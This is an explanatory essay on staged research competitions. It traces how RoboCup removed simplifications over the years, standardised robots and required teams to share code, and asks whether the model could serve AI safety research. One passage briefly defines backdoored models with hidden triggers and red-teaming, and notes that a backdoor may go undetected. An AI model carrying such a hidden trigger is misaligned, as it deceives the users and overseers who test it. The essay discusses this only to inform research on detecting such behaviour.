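# Designing staged research competitions for AI safety

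## What is a staged research competition?

A staged research competition is a contest held in successive editions or rounds, each closer to a real problem than the last. The organiser, which sets and scores the task, picks a goal that nobody can reach yet and starts with an easier version of it. The entrants, who may be teams of people or AI systems, attempt that version until they can do it reasonably well. The organiser then removes some of what made it easy, and they try again. The best-known example is RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament that has run since 1997.

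### RoboCup and its distant goal

RoboCup grew out of a workshop on grand challenges in AI that a group of Japanese researchers organised in Tokyo in October 1992. According to RoboCup's published history, the group then studied whether robot soccer was technically and financially feasible, drafted rules and built prototypes. In June 1993 Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, Hiroaki Kitano and others decided to launch a "Robot J-League", named after Japan's new professional soccer league. Within a month researchers abroad were asking to join, and the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative. Alan Mackworth, at the University of British Columbia, had independently proposed soccer-playing robots in 1992. A trial event in Osaka in 1996 drew eight teams to its simulation league. The first official tournament followed in Nagoya in 1997, with more than 40 physical and simulated teams in total.

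RoboCup's goal, as stated in its *Objective*, is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winners by the middle of the 21st century, under the official rules of FIFA, soccer's governing body. People usually shorten the date to "by 2050", and it seems to be a later addition. In *RoboCup*, their paper on the first tournament, Kitano, Asada and colleagues wanted a team that could beat Brazil and expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries".

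RoboCup's founders said that a soccer robot would itself have little social or economic impact. They expected the value to come from the technology that people would have to invent along the way. They called RoboCup a "landmark project", modelled on the Apollo programme, whose direct economic return they also thought slim. They also called it a "standard problem", a common task on which researchers can compare methods. Their model for this was computer chess, which had served well because a program's rating gave a plain measure of progress. But IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov, so chess was becoming less useful as a research problem. Soccer was also harder in ways that mattered to roboticists: the field changes while a robot is still computing its move, each player perceives only part of the field through noisy sensors, and no single controller moves all the players.

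A goal this far away is useless as a test. In 1997 any robot team would have lost badly to Brazil, and nobody could have learned from the result which team had the better vision system or passing method. So the organiser needs intermediate tasks that current machines can partly do. Kitano and colleagues pointed to Mercury and Gemini, the American crewed spaceflight programmes that came before Apollo. Their own first subgoal was to build teams that play "reasonably well with modified rules". *The RoboCup Synthetic Agent Challenge 97* (Kitano, Tambe and colleagues, 1997) added three specific challenges for researchers working on software players.

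Recruitment is also a reason, though a more mundane one. Behnke remarks in *Robot Competitions* that a hopeless challenge will not attract participants. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises organisers to try a simple method on their problem before announcing it, to find out whether it is trivial or far too hard.

Progress toward the 2050 goal includes the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids, played at the 2026 tournament in Incheon, South Korea (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*). B-Human, from Bremen, played HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, and both used machines made by Booster Robotics. Reaching a full-sized team took 29 years. A match between two robot teams is weak evidence about how either would fare against people. *2026机器人世界杯收官* (陈, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Science Daily,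 counted 364 teams from 45 countries and regions at the tournament. Behnke counted 440 teams in 2006, so the tournament is no larger than it was two decades ago.

### Challenges, benchmarks and prizes

*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) defines a **challenge** as a skill-based scientific contest of limited duration that ends with a full ranking of the participants by a scoring metric fixed in advance. If a panel of judges evaluates the work instead, the paper calls the contest a **competition**. It defines a **benchmark** as an ongoing evaluation of methods under well-defined conditions, for standardised comparison, with no closing date. However, Kaggle, the largest contest platform, calls its scored challenges "competitions", and the term "staged competition" also covers both scored and judged events.

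Whether an event is a challenge or a benchmark affects how entrants behave. In *Towards impactful challenges*, Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023) describe a challenge as a way to collect solutions quickly. It lasts a couple of months, rivals do not share code directly, and it usually ends with one ranking based on one score. A benchmark can run indefinitely, its organisers want people to share as much as possible, and it produces a table that readers can sort by several measures. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) argues that the competition format is not well suited to drawing general conclusions.

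Roboticists have worried about the same thing. In *Competitions for Benchmarking*, Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues (2015) contrast experiments, which evaluate a specific hypothesis, with competitions, which usually evaluate the general abilities of a whole robot and push people to build something that works. A win is therefore decent evidence that a system worked on the day, but it doesn't show why the system worked or whether it would work again in a different building.

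In a **prize**, the organiser pays for a stated result and lets entrants choose the method and timetable. The classic case is the British Longitude Prize of 1714, offered for a way to determine a ship's longitude at sea. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, stress that the winner was John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker who succeeded with a marine chronometer after many established scientists had failed. Many challenges also award money, but the organiser of a pure prize sets only the final goal and need not include easier versions along the way.

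A staged competition combines the dated events and rankings of a challenge with something like the long life of a benchmark, and adds a planned change in the task. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024) notes that researchers come to expect a recurring challenge and reserve time for it, but repetition alone does not make a competition staged. CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, has taken place every two years since 1994, and the AI system AlphaFold demonstrated its unprecedented accuracy there. CASP is not staged, however, because its entrants predict the shapes of real proteins and there is no simplified task for the organisers to remove later.

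A competition can also be staged over a much shorter period. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens recommend splitting a contest from an obscure field into parts of gradually increasing complexity so that outsiders can get started, and six of the eight platforms they compared support this. RoboCup increases complexity in much the same way, but over decades. An organiser with only a few months cannot learn much from one round before setting the next.

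### What the organiser has to decide

Three design choices recur in staged competitions: how far to simplify the environment, whether to standardise the equipment, and whether to make entrants share their code.

A **simplification** is an artificial condition that makes the task easier than the real problem, and a **relaxation** removes or loosens a simplification in a later edition. RoboCup's simulation league is an extreme case of simplification. Its players were programs that moved figures around a two-dimensional field inside another program, the Soccer Server, so a research group could work on teamwork without owning a robot. According to Behnke, the rules in the leagues with physical robots moved closer to FIFA's as the robots got better.

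A **standard platform** is identical equipment that every entrant must use. Contests score whole systems, so when one robot beats another, it is often unclear whether the camera, the motors or the program that chose the move made the difference. RoboCup's four-legged league partly solved this problem by having every team use the same robot dog, Sony's Aibo. Teams could then compete only on perception and behaviour control. The drawback is that nobody in such a league improves the hardware.

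**Code release** means publishing an entrant's software after an edition so that others can build on it. Behnke wants organisers to require at least a detailed technical description from each team, and points out that where all teams share the same robot or simulator, newcomers can start directly from the winners' software. The choice of equipment therefore affects how useful released code is, since a walking program written for one machine may be of little use on another. Marot and colleagues observe that on platforms where entrants submit only their results, organisers can oblige only those in line for a prize to hand over their software, and the rest often do not share theirs.

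### When a score stops meaning much

The scores have to reflect the problem, so organisers usually score entries on a **held-out test set**, which is a set of test cases that entrants never see. CASP's organisers, for example, compare each prediction with a protein structure that only they know. DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted this arrangement for machine translation in 1986. Its scheme, known as the Common Task Framework, consists of public training data, a set of enrolled competitors and a referee who scores their entries on hidden data.

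**Overfitting** means doing well on a test by relying on features that the real problem lacks. Marot and colleagues report that one entrant in a contest on particle physics data used a script to resubmit slightly altered entries five times a day. The entrant came first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the hidden data.

**Saturation** happens when the top entrants all score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them. If the five best entrants each answer 98 or 99 of 100 questions correctly, their ranking is mostly luck.

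Staging addresses saturation fairly directly, because the organiser has a harder version ready when scores bunch up near the maximum. It may also help against overfitting, since a trick that depends on an artificial feature of the test stops working once the organiser removes that feature. However, scores from different years are no longer directly comparable.

### From robot soccer to AI safety

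The idea of extending RoboCup's method to the rest of AI has had serious backing. In August 2019 the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence released Gil and Selman's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), which recommended "sustained community-driven AI challenges", meaning sequences of challenges that build on one another. The roadmap criticised existing million-dollar prizes for attracting attention but leading to idiosyncratic solutions that do not generalise. It also argued that contests with shared datasets and scoreboards tend to pick out narrow, unconnected problems.

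Gil and Selman named RoboCup as a good model for better challenges. They wanted challenges to be "decomposable", so that a community could break an ambitious problem into more tractable ones and spread these over a sensible timeline. Participating researchers would write the rules. After each event, the teams would meet to share their approaches and open-source software and revise the rules, then prepare for the next round. RoboCup already worked roughly like this, with each league's participants electing the committee that defines its rules. Their roadmap also suggested applying the model to problems of social good, including safety, health and privacy.

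This recommendation comes from people who knew the field well, but it is not evidence that the method works. The roadmap cited RoboCup as an example without discussing how far robot soccer would have come with no tournament, and Behnke, who calls competitions a driving force of technological development, had written the 2006 rules for RoboCup's humanoid league. The roadmap also warned that overly simple testbeds can produce "illusory progress", which looks impressive in the lab but does not transfer to the real world. The proposal to let entrants write the rules does little harm in robot soccer, but it is less obviously harmless if the entrants are companies and the contest scores the safety of their own products.

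"AI safety" is a loose label, and the problems that matter for contests differ in kind. One is finding hidden behaviours in a model, such as a **backdoor** (or trojan), which someone has planted and which appears only when a particular trigger is present. Another is resisting misuse. A model should refuse to help someone build a weapon even if the request is carefully worded, and researchers check this by **red-teaming**, or attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. A third is handling goals that are hard to specify. A programmer can write down how to score a soccer match but not what makes an answer honest or a household robot considerate, so the system has to learn this from people's examples and judgements, and it may learn something subtly different. A fourth is cooperation between agents, because AI systems with different owners may each do what is best for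 their own owner and leave everybody worse off.

A method that advanced robotics might also advance research on problems like these, though soccer is an imperfect precedent. Anyone can count goals, but a model in which nobody has found a backdoor may have none or may have a well-hidden one. People who want to misuse a model also won't follow a competition's rules. Still, safety researchers are in much the same position as RoboCup's founders were in 1993, because nobody can yet run a fair test on the full problem, and a solution to a toy version may turn out to be of very little use.

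## How did robot soccer simplify its world, and how were the simplifications removed?

A soccer robot has to find the ball, the goals and the other robots in its camera image. It also has to estimate where it is and which way it is facing, a task called localisation. In RoboCup's early years, both tasks were very hard for a small robot with a weak processor, so the organisers coloured and lit the field to make them easier.

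The history of these aids is easiest to follow in the Standard Platform League. It began in 1998 as the league for Sony's Aibo robot dogs and moved to a two-legged robot, the NAO, in 2008 and 2009. RoboCup keeps the league's old rule books online, and they show when most of the changes were made.

| Edition | Beacons | Goals | Ball | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First years | six | two colours | orange | dedicated lamps, 1,000–1,500 lux |
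| 2005 | four | yellow and sky-blue | orange | ceiling lights, about 1,000 lux |
| 2007 | two | yellow and sky-blue | orange | ceiling lights, about 1,000 lux |
| 2008 (NAO) | none | yellow and sky-blue | orange | ceiling lights, about 1,000 lux |
| 2012 | none | both yellow | orange | ceiling lights, no set brightness |
| 2015 | none | both white | orange | ceiling lights, changes during play accepted |
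| 2016 | none | both white | black and white | as in 2015, with an outdoor trial |
| 2017 | none | both white | black and white | window light where possible |

### What the beacons did

The beacons were coloured posts around the edge of the field. RoboCup's *Sony Four Legged Robot Football League Rule Book* (2004), which set the rules for 2005, specifies four. Each had a pink band and a band in the colour of the nearer goal, and the order of the bands differed between the left and right sides of the field, so a robot could tell all four apart. When a robot saw a beacon, it could judge the beacon's direction by its place in the image and the beacon's distance by its apparent size. Seeing two beacons was enough to work out the robot's position and heading.

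In practice the measurements were noisy and a robot often had no beacon in view, so nearly every team's program kept a running estimate of the robot's position. Some used a particle filter, which holds many guesses about the position. The program shifts all the guesses whenever the robot walks, and when it sees a beacon, the program favours the guesses that fit the sighting and discards the others. Other teams used a Kalman filter, which keeps a single best guess and a margin of error. This took less computing, which mattered because the Aibo's processor could not handle enough guesses for particle filters to work well.

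Taking beacons away left a robot with fewer sightings to correct its estimate of its position. Under RoboCup's 2007 rule book only two remained, one at each end of the halfway line, and RoboCup's 2008 rule book for the NAO has none. The organisers could drop the last beacons partly because the NAO's hardware made them unnecessary. The NAO was taller than the Aibo and had a better camera, so it could see much more of the field, including the white lines. Aibo teams had made little use of the lines because one stretch of line looks much like another, and because the robots were white too.

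### Why fewer landmarks made vision easier

The beacons helped with localisation but made vision harder, because each colour added to the field was another one that the robots had to tell apart from the rest. An Aibo's program usually recognised objects with a colour look-up table, which assigned each colour the camera could report to a class such as ball orange or beacon pink. Team members built the table at the venue by taking pictures and marking the colours by hand, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Using the table, the program grouped neighbouring pixels of the same class into blobs and checked each one, for example to make sure that an orange blob was the ball and not part of a red uniform.

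Blue caused particular trouble because it was on one goal and some of the beacons, but also on spectators' jeans, and the Aibo's camera tinted parts of its image blue. People in the league knew about the problem years before they solved it. According to a summary of the 2007 rules posted by Bowdoin College, a proposal to change the colours of the blue goal and the blue uniforms took the most discussion and experiment, but it did not get into the rules. Pink disappeared that year, but blue stayed on the goal until 2012, when the organisers made both goals yellow. They then allowed referees to wear blue jeans, since a robot could no longer mistake them for a goalpost.

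With fewer colours to separate, teams could try other methods. HTWK Robots and another German team, Nao Devils, tried working without the look-up table. Their programs inferred the colours of the field and the objects on it from changes in brightness and from general knowledge, such as the fact that most of the floor is green. Others began to find the field lines with the Hough transform, a standard technique for detecting straight lines in an image. The NAO's better camera and faster processor also made these methods possible, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the simpler colours.

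By 2014 the organisers had made localisation much harder but had done nothing to make vision hard again. They could have borrowed ideas from real soccer, where balls and uniforms vary from match to match. Counting the aids still on the field would have suggested that the whole game was getting harder, even though vision was getting easier.

### A field that looks the same from both ends

Making both goals yellow in 2012 probably made localisation harder than removing any other simplification did. When the goals had different colours, a robot could tell which way it was facing from one glimpse of a goal. Once they matched, the field looked the same after a half turn, so from any position a robot would see the same lines and goals as it would from the opposite point of the field, facing the opposite way.

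A robot cannot tell which of the twin positions is right by looking at the field. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, an image changes the odds between two positions only if it is more likely from one than from the other. An image of a symmetric field is equally likely from both twins, so the odds stay the same. A robot that has mistaken one twin for the other will therefore keep its mistaken belief and may attack its own goal.

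The rules supplied some of the missing information. Under RoboCup's 2012 rule book, every robot began each half on a sideline in its own half of the field, so it could tell at the start which of its two possible positions was correct and only had to keep track from there. It could still lose track, for instance after a fall or after somebody picked it up and put it down elsewhere. B-Human (2012) added an "own side model" to keep position tracking reliable, and a measure of "side confidence" to help a robot recover after being moved. The team also wrote a behaviour for robots it described as "alone and confused".

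In other teams, robots relied on their teammates. A goalkeeper rarely leaves its goal, so it can tell the others when the ball is at its end of the field. A lost robot that also sees the ball can then choose between its two possible positions. UT Austin Villa, which won the league's 2012 tournament, built a localisation simulator to develop and test a solution for the whole team. One team had its goalkeeper make a distinctive sound to give away the location of the home goal. Another approach was to map the hall around the field, which isn't symmetric even when the field is.

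That last idea was close to something the organisers wanted to prevent. If a robot can orient itself by its surroundings, its team can place a landmark there to help it. The 2012 rules therefore let the head referee move objects or people that seemed to be serving as landmarks. The organisers explained that robots should manage with the field and its "normal" surroundings. They left the referee to judge what counted as a planted landmark and do not seem to have found a precise definition, which is understandable because an ordinary object, such as a coat on a chair, can also serve as one.

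Two years later, no single best method had emerged. Teams still used particle and Kalman filters, now extended with field lines, careful starting positions and information shared between robots. The symmetric field had led teams to have their robots cooperate on localisation, which they had less reason to do before, but it had not led to a fundamentally new method.

The separate Humanoid League, in which teams may build their own robots, also made both its goals yellow in 2013. *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) reports that some people had expected scores to fall because strikers would get lost, while others had expected them to rise because of own goals. The average number of goals dropped in the league's middle size class but barely changed among the smallest robots. Gerndt and colleagues suspect that own goals made up for most of the drop in ordinary goals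 among the smallest robots, but nobody had recorded own goals, so this could not be confirmed.

### Light, ball and grass

A colour table works only under the light in which it was made, so Sony's draft rules (1998) specify a brightness of 1,000 to 1,500 lux, at least twice that of a well-lit office, and a colour temperature close to daylight. In RoboCup's 2003 rule book, the organisers published measurements of the field colours and of the lighting at the previous contest, and promised similar lighting. From 2005 they allowed only ceiling lights, though still at about 1,000 lux. By 2012 the rules no longer specified a brightness.

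The organisers finally made vision harder between 2015 and 2017. Under RoboCup's 2015 rules, the goals became white and games continued even if a bulb failed or sunlight came through a window. A colour table made in the morning might now be wrong by the afternoon or at one end of the field.

RoboCup's 2016 rule book replaced the orange hockey ball with a foam ball printed in black and white, like an ordinary soccer ball. Programs could no longer pick out the ball by colour, because the lines and goalposts were also white, so they had to recognise it by shape or pattern. The new ball was about 50% wider, which presumably offset some of the difficulty. Teams could now design jerseys in any colour, but to limit confusion, the rules prohibited large pictures of the ball and white stripes on green.

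In the same year, eight teams played their first-round games in a glass pavilion, under natural light and on artificial grass. Under RoboCup's 2017 rules, every team played on artificial grass, and the organisers placed fields near or under windows where possible. They asked for at least 300 lux over most of the field and aimed to keep the brightest patch less than ten times as bright as the darkest. They dropped the separate outdoor event because all teams now played in much the same conditions.

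The league had already tried relaxations on a few volunteers in 2004, in side events with variable lighting and unfamiliar landmarks. In its plans for the next year's challenges, RoboCup (2005) noted that many teams had stayed away or done badly, and proposed repeating the events with minor changes. The main competition did not officially accept changing light until eleven years after the 2004 events. Evidently, a side event can show that entrants are not ready without disrupting the main competition much, but it gives them much less reason to prepare.

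The small field is one simplification that hardly changed. RoboCup's 2013 rule book enlarged the playing area to 9 by 6 metres, and its 2023 rule book has a standard field with the same total area. This was partly because few laboratories have space to practise on a bigger field.

### Robots that were not ready to play

The Humanoid League, which started in 2002, simplified the requirements on the robots as well as their surroundings. About a dozen teams entered the first event, with robots between 20 and 180 centimetres tall. Baltes, Sadeghnejad and colleagues (2014), in *RoboCup Humanoid League Rule Developments 2002–2014 and Future Perspectives*, recall that several could not run on batteries and needed external power. Some used a separate computer for image processing, and a few could not act on their own, so a person steered them towards the ball by remote control. The robots could not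 yet play a match, so they stood on one leg, took penalty kicks and gave a free demonstration before judges.

The organisers let all the robots compete but discounted some results using what they called performance factors. A goal by a remote-controlled robot counted half as much as a goal by an autonomous one. Commercially built robots received a smaller penalty, because the organisers wanted teams to try out their own designs. A team with a half-finished robot could therefore take part and still gain by finishing it. By 2004 every robot was autonomous and did its own computing, and the organisers removed the factors. For 2005 RoboCup banned cables to external devices during competition and required robots to act autonomously throughout. The change took only two years, though cheaper electronics may have contributed as much to the speed as the scoring did.

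The Standard Platform League also used rewards of this kind. A robot that walked to its own kick-off position could stand closer to the ball than one that a referee had to carry there. The referee started play with a whistle from the quarter-finals of 2015, and in ordinary games generally from 2016. The radio signal that had previously started the robots came 15 seconds later, so a robot that could hear the whistle got a head start, but one that couldn't was still able to play.

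In 2005 the Humanoid League moved its smallest robots from penalty kicks to two-against-two matches, then to three against three in 2008 and four against four in 2014. It also removed the landmarks at the corners and sidelines, and in 2010 it removed the extra lighting. In 2015 it introduced white goalposts, a ball that had to be at least half white, and artificial grass, two years before the Standard Platform League moved all its teams onto grass.

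The leagues sometimes moved away from real soccer, however. The Humanoid League had free kicks from 2004 to 2007, then abolished them because they slowed the game down too much. Instead, it removed an offending robot for 30 seconds, as in ice hockey. The Standard Platform League had to simplify its game in 2008, when its teams received the NAO, a robot that could fall over. Each side had two NAOs instead of four Aibos, and penalty kicks had no goalkeeper. The rule book marks several of these concessions "for 2008 only", so entrants knew they were temporary.

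### Which restrictions does a contest need?

Removing simplifications usually means giving entrants fewer aids, but the Humanoid League also banned some of the entrants' own solutions. In the league's early matches, Team Osaka won twice in a row with a robot whose camera had a 360-degree view. After several years of discussion, most participants felt that a humanoid should have human-like senses, and the organisers banned such cameras along with laser, ultrasound and infrared distance sensors. Baltes and colleagues do not think losing the distance sensors was much of a sacrifice, because ordinary colour cameras had been the main sensor from the start. The ban would be hard to justify if the goal were simply to play good soccer, but it makes sense if the goal is a fair match against people.

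The Middle Size League, which uses wheeled robots, takes the opposite approach. RoboCup's stated philosophy is that the league's rules should avoid constraining a robot's mechanics, sensors or communication equipment unless a constraint seems necessary "to foster scientific progress or to ensure a fair competition". It gives the example of the ban on global vision, meaning a camera that watches the whole field from outside. Such a camera would largely remove the problem of localisation, so the ban keeps that problem in the competition while leaving teams free to choose how to solve it.

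The league also asks teams to design robots without assuming anything about the spectators or how the field's surroundings will look. Anyone who finds a gap in the rules is asked to report it instead of exploiting it. This second request relies on goodwill because there is no obvious way to enforce it.

The league's rule book reproduces FIFA's laws of the game and adds a note wherever robot soccer departs from them. Readers can therefore see which departures remain, and an organiser who wants to remove one can start by deleting its note.

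### Eleven against eleven

In 2026 the Standard Platform and Humanoid Leagues merged into the Humanoid Soccer League. RoboCup's report, *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), dates the eleven-a-side game between B-Human and HTWK Robots to 5 July. The two teams had finished first and second in the middle of three size divisions, according to AIhub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026). B-Human won 4–0. The German research centre DFKI (2026), which runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, credits the team's passing for the win.

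The game came well ahead of expectations. In 2014, when four robots a side was new, Baltes and colleagues expected the Humanoid League to reach eleven a side in 2050. Ubbo Visser, the president of the RoboCup Federation, told Smith that teamwork and skills had been improving for years, but that new humanoid hardware combined with AI had put the game "on another level". If he is right, much of the recent jump came from a better robot and general advances in AI, not only from the sequence of rule changes.

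It was also an exhibition match, which the teams played after the official competition and for only one half. The field was significantly larger than usual but, judging by later tournaments, probably still small. In August, B-Human played in Beijing on fields of 22 by 14 metres, which DFKI (2026) describes as much larger than those at earlier RoboCup tournaments. They cover about 4 percent of the area of a standard 105-by-68-metre pitch. In one of the two Beijing competitions, matches had two ten-minute halves, the same length as in Sony's draft rules of 1998.

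## What did standard robots and shared code contribute?

RoboCup's Standard Platform League gave every team the same robot, so a better result had to come from better software. B-Human's early history suggests how much hardware can matter when teams use different robots. The team started in the Humanoid League in 2006 with robots built from Bioloid construction kits. Röfer and Laue, who supervise the team, write in *On B-Human's Code Releases in the Standard Platform League* that these robots were its main weakness. In 2009 B-Human moved its software to the Standard Platform League's NAO robot and won the league's world championship that year and in each of the next two. By 2013 it had lost only one official game there. The team also faced different opponents in the new league, so its improvement can't be attributed to the hardware alone.

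Identical robots also let teams run each other's programs. In the last Aibo years the GermanTeam, a joint team of several German universities, gave an American team, the Northern Bites, a runnable copy of its program to practise against. According to B-Human, teams mailed robots to Dortmund and Bremen to form shared pools in 2021, when the pandemic stopped most travel. Their programs then played on other teams' robots, on fields the programmers could not visit. This was a good test of whether a program worked only on the robot its programmers had tuned it for.

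Standard robots are not always identical, however. At the 2026 tournament, UT Austin (2026) borrowed a third robot from a shared pool to complete its side. The borrowed robot's cameras and firmware differed from those of the team's own two robots, and the team spent much of the first two days adapting its software to that robot and the new field.

### From the Aibo to the NAO

The Aibo was fairly sturdy and, with four legs, rarely fell over, so teams could focus on playing soccer. They found that it walked faster and more steadily on its forearms than on its paws. It could also trap the ball under its chin and carry it sideways past a defender. In the league's last few Aibo years, teams increasingly used machine learning to tune these movements.

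Sony stopped making the robot in 2006. After an open call for proposals in 2007, the league chose Aldebaran's NAO to replace it.

The change to two-legged robots set the level of play back by about five years, and the games returned to roughly the level of the Aibos only around 2013. Two-legged robots fell over, and experience with four-legged ones was little help. The three best teams of 2009 had each written their own walking engine, the program that turns a command such as "forward at this speed" into joint movements. A team with excellent vision and tactics could do little against one whose robots reached the ball first and fell less often. Passing suffered too, because slow robots that might fall over were poor teammates.

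In return, the league began working on two-legged walking, which a team that is supposed to beat human players will eventually need. With the Aibo, the games would have stayed better for a while, but the league would have come no closer to solving this problem. The organisers were not free to choose, though, because Sony had effectively made the decision.

The NAO then remained the standard robot for 17 years. As early as 2014, people in the league blamed many of the remaining limitations on the hardware, including feet whose shape made accurate kicking difficult. In 2025, B-Human demonstrated its software on a newer robot in its *Open Research Challenge* and called the NAO "exhausted" as a route to the 2050 goal, especially for research on movement. By then the NAO's manufacturer no longer existed. In a league with a standard platform, no team can upgrade by itself when the robot becomes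 outdated.

### A faster change to Booster's robots

The next change of robot took months instead of years. HTWK Leipzig has had robots from the Beijing company Booster Robotics since April 2025. Its team, HTWK Robots, moved its NAO software to them and won the Humanoid League's KidSize title that summer. B-Human showed its software running on the larger Booster T1 at the same tournament and switched to the smaller K1 for 2026. The K1 is about 95 centimetres tall, weighs roughly 19.5 kilograms and has 22 joints.

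One reason for the speed was a new way of making robots walk, which uses reinforcement learning. A program tries out movements, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward, for instance for moving quickly without falling. The resulting policy converts sensor readings into motor commands. Booster publishes a trained walking policy and its training software, Booster Gym. The HULKs, a team from Hamburg, started with Booster's policy, according to their *Team Description Paper* (2026). *rUNSWift Team Description* (Sammut, Aamaratunga and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports using existing walking and vision models, which the team plans to replace with its own. In 2009 no team had a ready-made walk of that quality to start from.

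Some teams had also prepared for a change of robot. B-Human's software descends from the GermanTeam's, which had moved from the Aibo to the Bioloid and then to the NAO. Its developers avoided building directly on Sony's software for the Aibo or Aldebaran's for the NAO because each existed only on its own robot. In 2013, Röfer and Laue wrote that the league might one day switch robots again.

Most of B-Human's NAO modules worked on the T1 after some adaptation. A few needed unusual fixes. For example, the program that recognises the referee's whistle was trained on recordings with a higher sampling rate than the K1's microphones offer, so the team converts the sound first. But according to B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026), the team replaced its code for walking, kicking and standing up with learned policies and dropped support for the NAO. So the movement code, which had mattered most in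 2009, was also the code most closely tied to the robot.

The change still had drawbacks. The Standard Platform League's best teams played seven a side in 2024, but most matches in 2026 had three robots a side and some had five. The HULKs, who came fourth in 2023 and 2024, finished 14th of 16 in their new division. These rankings are not directly comparable, however, because the HULKs now faced several strong teams from the former Humanoid League.

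### The merger of 2025

On 20 July 2025 RoboCup's board announced a reorganisation that ended the Standard Platform League. *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (Visser, 2025) explained that the board wanted to combine the advances of all the soccer leagues in humanoid soccer. The Standard Platform League and the Humanoid League's KidSize division were to start merging immediately. The board also made 2027 the last year of international competition for the wheeled and simulation soccer leagues, though they may continue at regional events.

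The new Humanoid Soccer League does not prescribe a robot. RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* said teams could enter commercial robots, their own machines or a mix of the two, within limits on body proportions and sensors. It gave a more direct comparison of approaches as one reason for merging. It is hard to see how comparison becomes more direct if the robots differ, since the point of the old league was that a difference in results had to come from the software.

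The league's Middle Division still had a standard platform in practice, though no rule required one. All 16 of its teams chose the K1, and B-Human's *At a Glance* describes the division as effectively a software competition. Price and convenience presumably helped. In January 2026 RoboCup (2026) announced a special edition of the K1 and 12 more that Booster would lend out, so a team bringing two robots could borrow up to three. Under the old league, few teams could afford the ten NAOs needed for a full five-a-side practice match. UT Austin partly credits the T1 for the growth of the larger-robot division in which it competes, from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

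This makes RoboCup dependent on a manufacturer for the third time, perhaps more than before. Booster supplies the robots, the loan pool and the starting code, and has also started its own soccer tournament. Booster's robots won all three divisions, according to AAP's *Booster Robotics' Humanoid Robots Claim All Championship Titles at RoboCup 2026*, a company press release. *HTWK Robots* (Tilgner, Seering and colleagues, 2026) lists Booster as the first author's affiliation, so at least one member of a leading team has ties to the supplier. Nothing suggests that this affected a result, and HTWK Robots lost the 2026 final to B-Human, but an organiser should want to know about such ties.

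The open rules do offer some protection. If Booster stopped making robots, as Sony did, teams could switch to another eligible model, such as one from Unitree or Fourier, without waiting for the league to choose a successor.

### How B-Human gave its code away

B-Human has released its software after every world championship since 2008, at first voluntarily. Each release came out in the autumn with a long report on how to install and use it. Röfer and Laue say the team benefits too, because the report also serves as the final report of the year's student project and as an introduction for new members.

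The GermanTeam's history had made the software unusually easy to reuse. Its member universities competed against each other at local events and played as one team at RoboCup, so their shared program had to hold several rival solutions to the same problem. B-Human's framework therefore consists of small modules with fixed inputs and outputs. One module might take in a camera image and output the ball's position. A team with a better idea can write another module that produces the same kind of output and switch to it by changing a line in a configuration file. By 2013 the system had nearly 100 modules.

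The early releases had two restrictions, both meant to stop the league from filling up with copies of B-Human. First, the team left out its robots' behaviour (the part that decides when to shoot or where to stand), some special kicks, and anything a student was still writing a thesis about. Second, the licence required users to announce on the league's mailing list that they were using the code and to replace more than one major part of it. Röfer and Laue called this the best trade-off between helping the league and preventing copies from dominating it.

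By 2013, at least seven teams had built their software on B-Human's framework, and at least seven more had used parts of it. NTU Robot PAL, which built on the framework, came third at the 2011 world championship. The walk was the part teams most often used without the rest of the framework. UT Austin Villa used B-Human's 2011 walk when it won the 2012 title, beating B-Human in the final, the only official game B-Human had lost. By 2025, at least 35 teams had used some of B-Human's code over 17 years, though this total doesn't show how many relied on it at any one time. Both the 2013 and 2025 counts come from B-Human itself.

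Code also moved from other teams to B-Human, but less often. B-Human received no bug fixes from users in the first five years, and it did not publish its own fixes either. B-Human's *Software Survey 2026* (2026) lists only one component from another team, a whistle detector by the Nao Devils, which B-Human rewrote. B-Human's releases were closer to a yearly publication than to a project that many teams maintain together.

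B-Human later dropped its main restriction. It changed its licence in 2021 and again in 2022, when it announced its first complete release, including the behaviour code. Anyone with enough NAOs could then run the world champion's program or download a ready-made copy to practise against.

By then the league was adopting a similar arrangement in its own rules. RoboCup's *SPL Rules 2024* (2024) allow teams to use one another's code if they credit it, but each team must have made at least one new contribution in the past three years and use it in every game. The contribution must be to a part that matters in play, such as ball detection, localisation or walking. Retraining another team's machine-learning model on new data does not count, nor does behaviour written by hand.

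The same rules make code release compulsory. A team that missed the deadline of 15 October 2024 received a penalty that would count against its applications for three years. This gives teams a reason to comply because most want to return to RoboCup, whereas a one-off contest has no similar leverage after awarding its prizes. The deadline seems to work, as four teams announced their releases on the RoboCup mailing list between 15 and 17 October 2025 (RoboCup 2025).

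### One code base for most of simulated soccer

In the two-dimensional simulation league, which has no physical robots to hinder sharing, teams have shared code almost from the start. FC Portugal, the 2000 champion, extended software by the previous champion, CMUnited, and several teams later switched to code from the 2003 champion, UvA Trilearn.

The largest change came in 2010, when the Japanese team HELIOS released agent2d, the code for a basic working team, and supporting tools. According to Prokopenko and Wang (2016), in *Disruptive innovations in RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, nearly 80% of the league's teams switched to it over the next few years, a change they compare to standardising the hardware. New teams no longer had to work out how a player tracks or kicks the ball, and could start with tactics.

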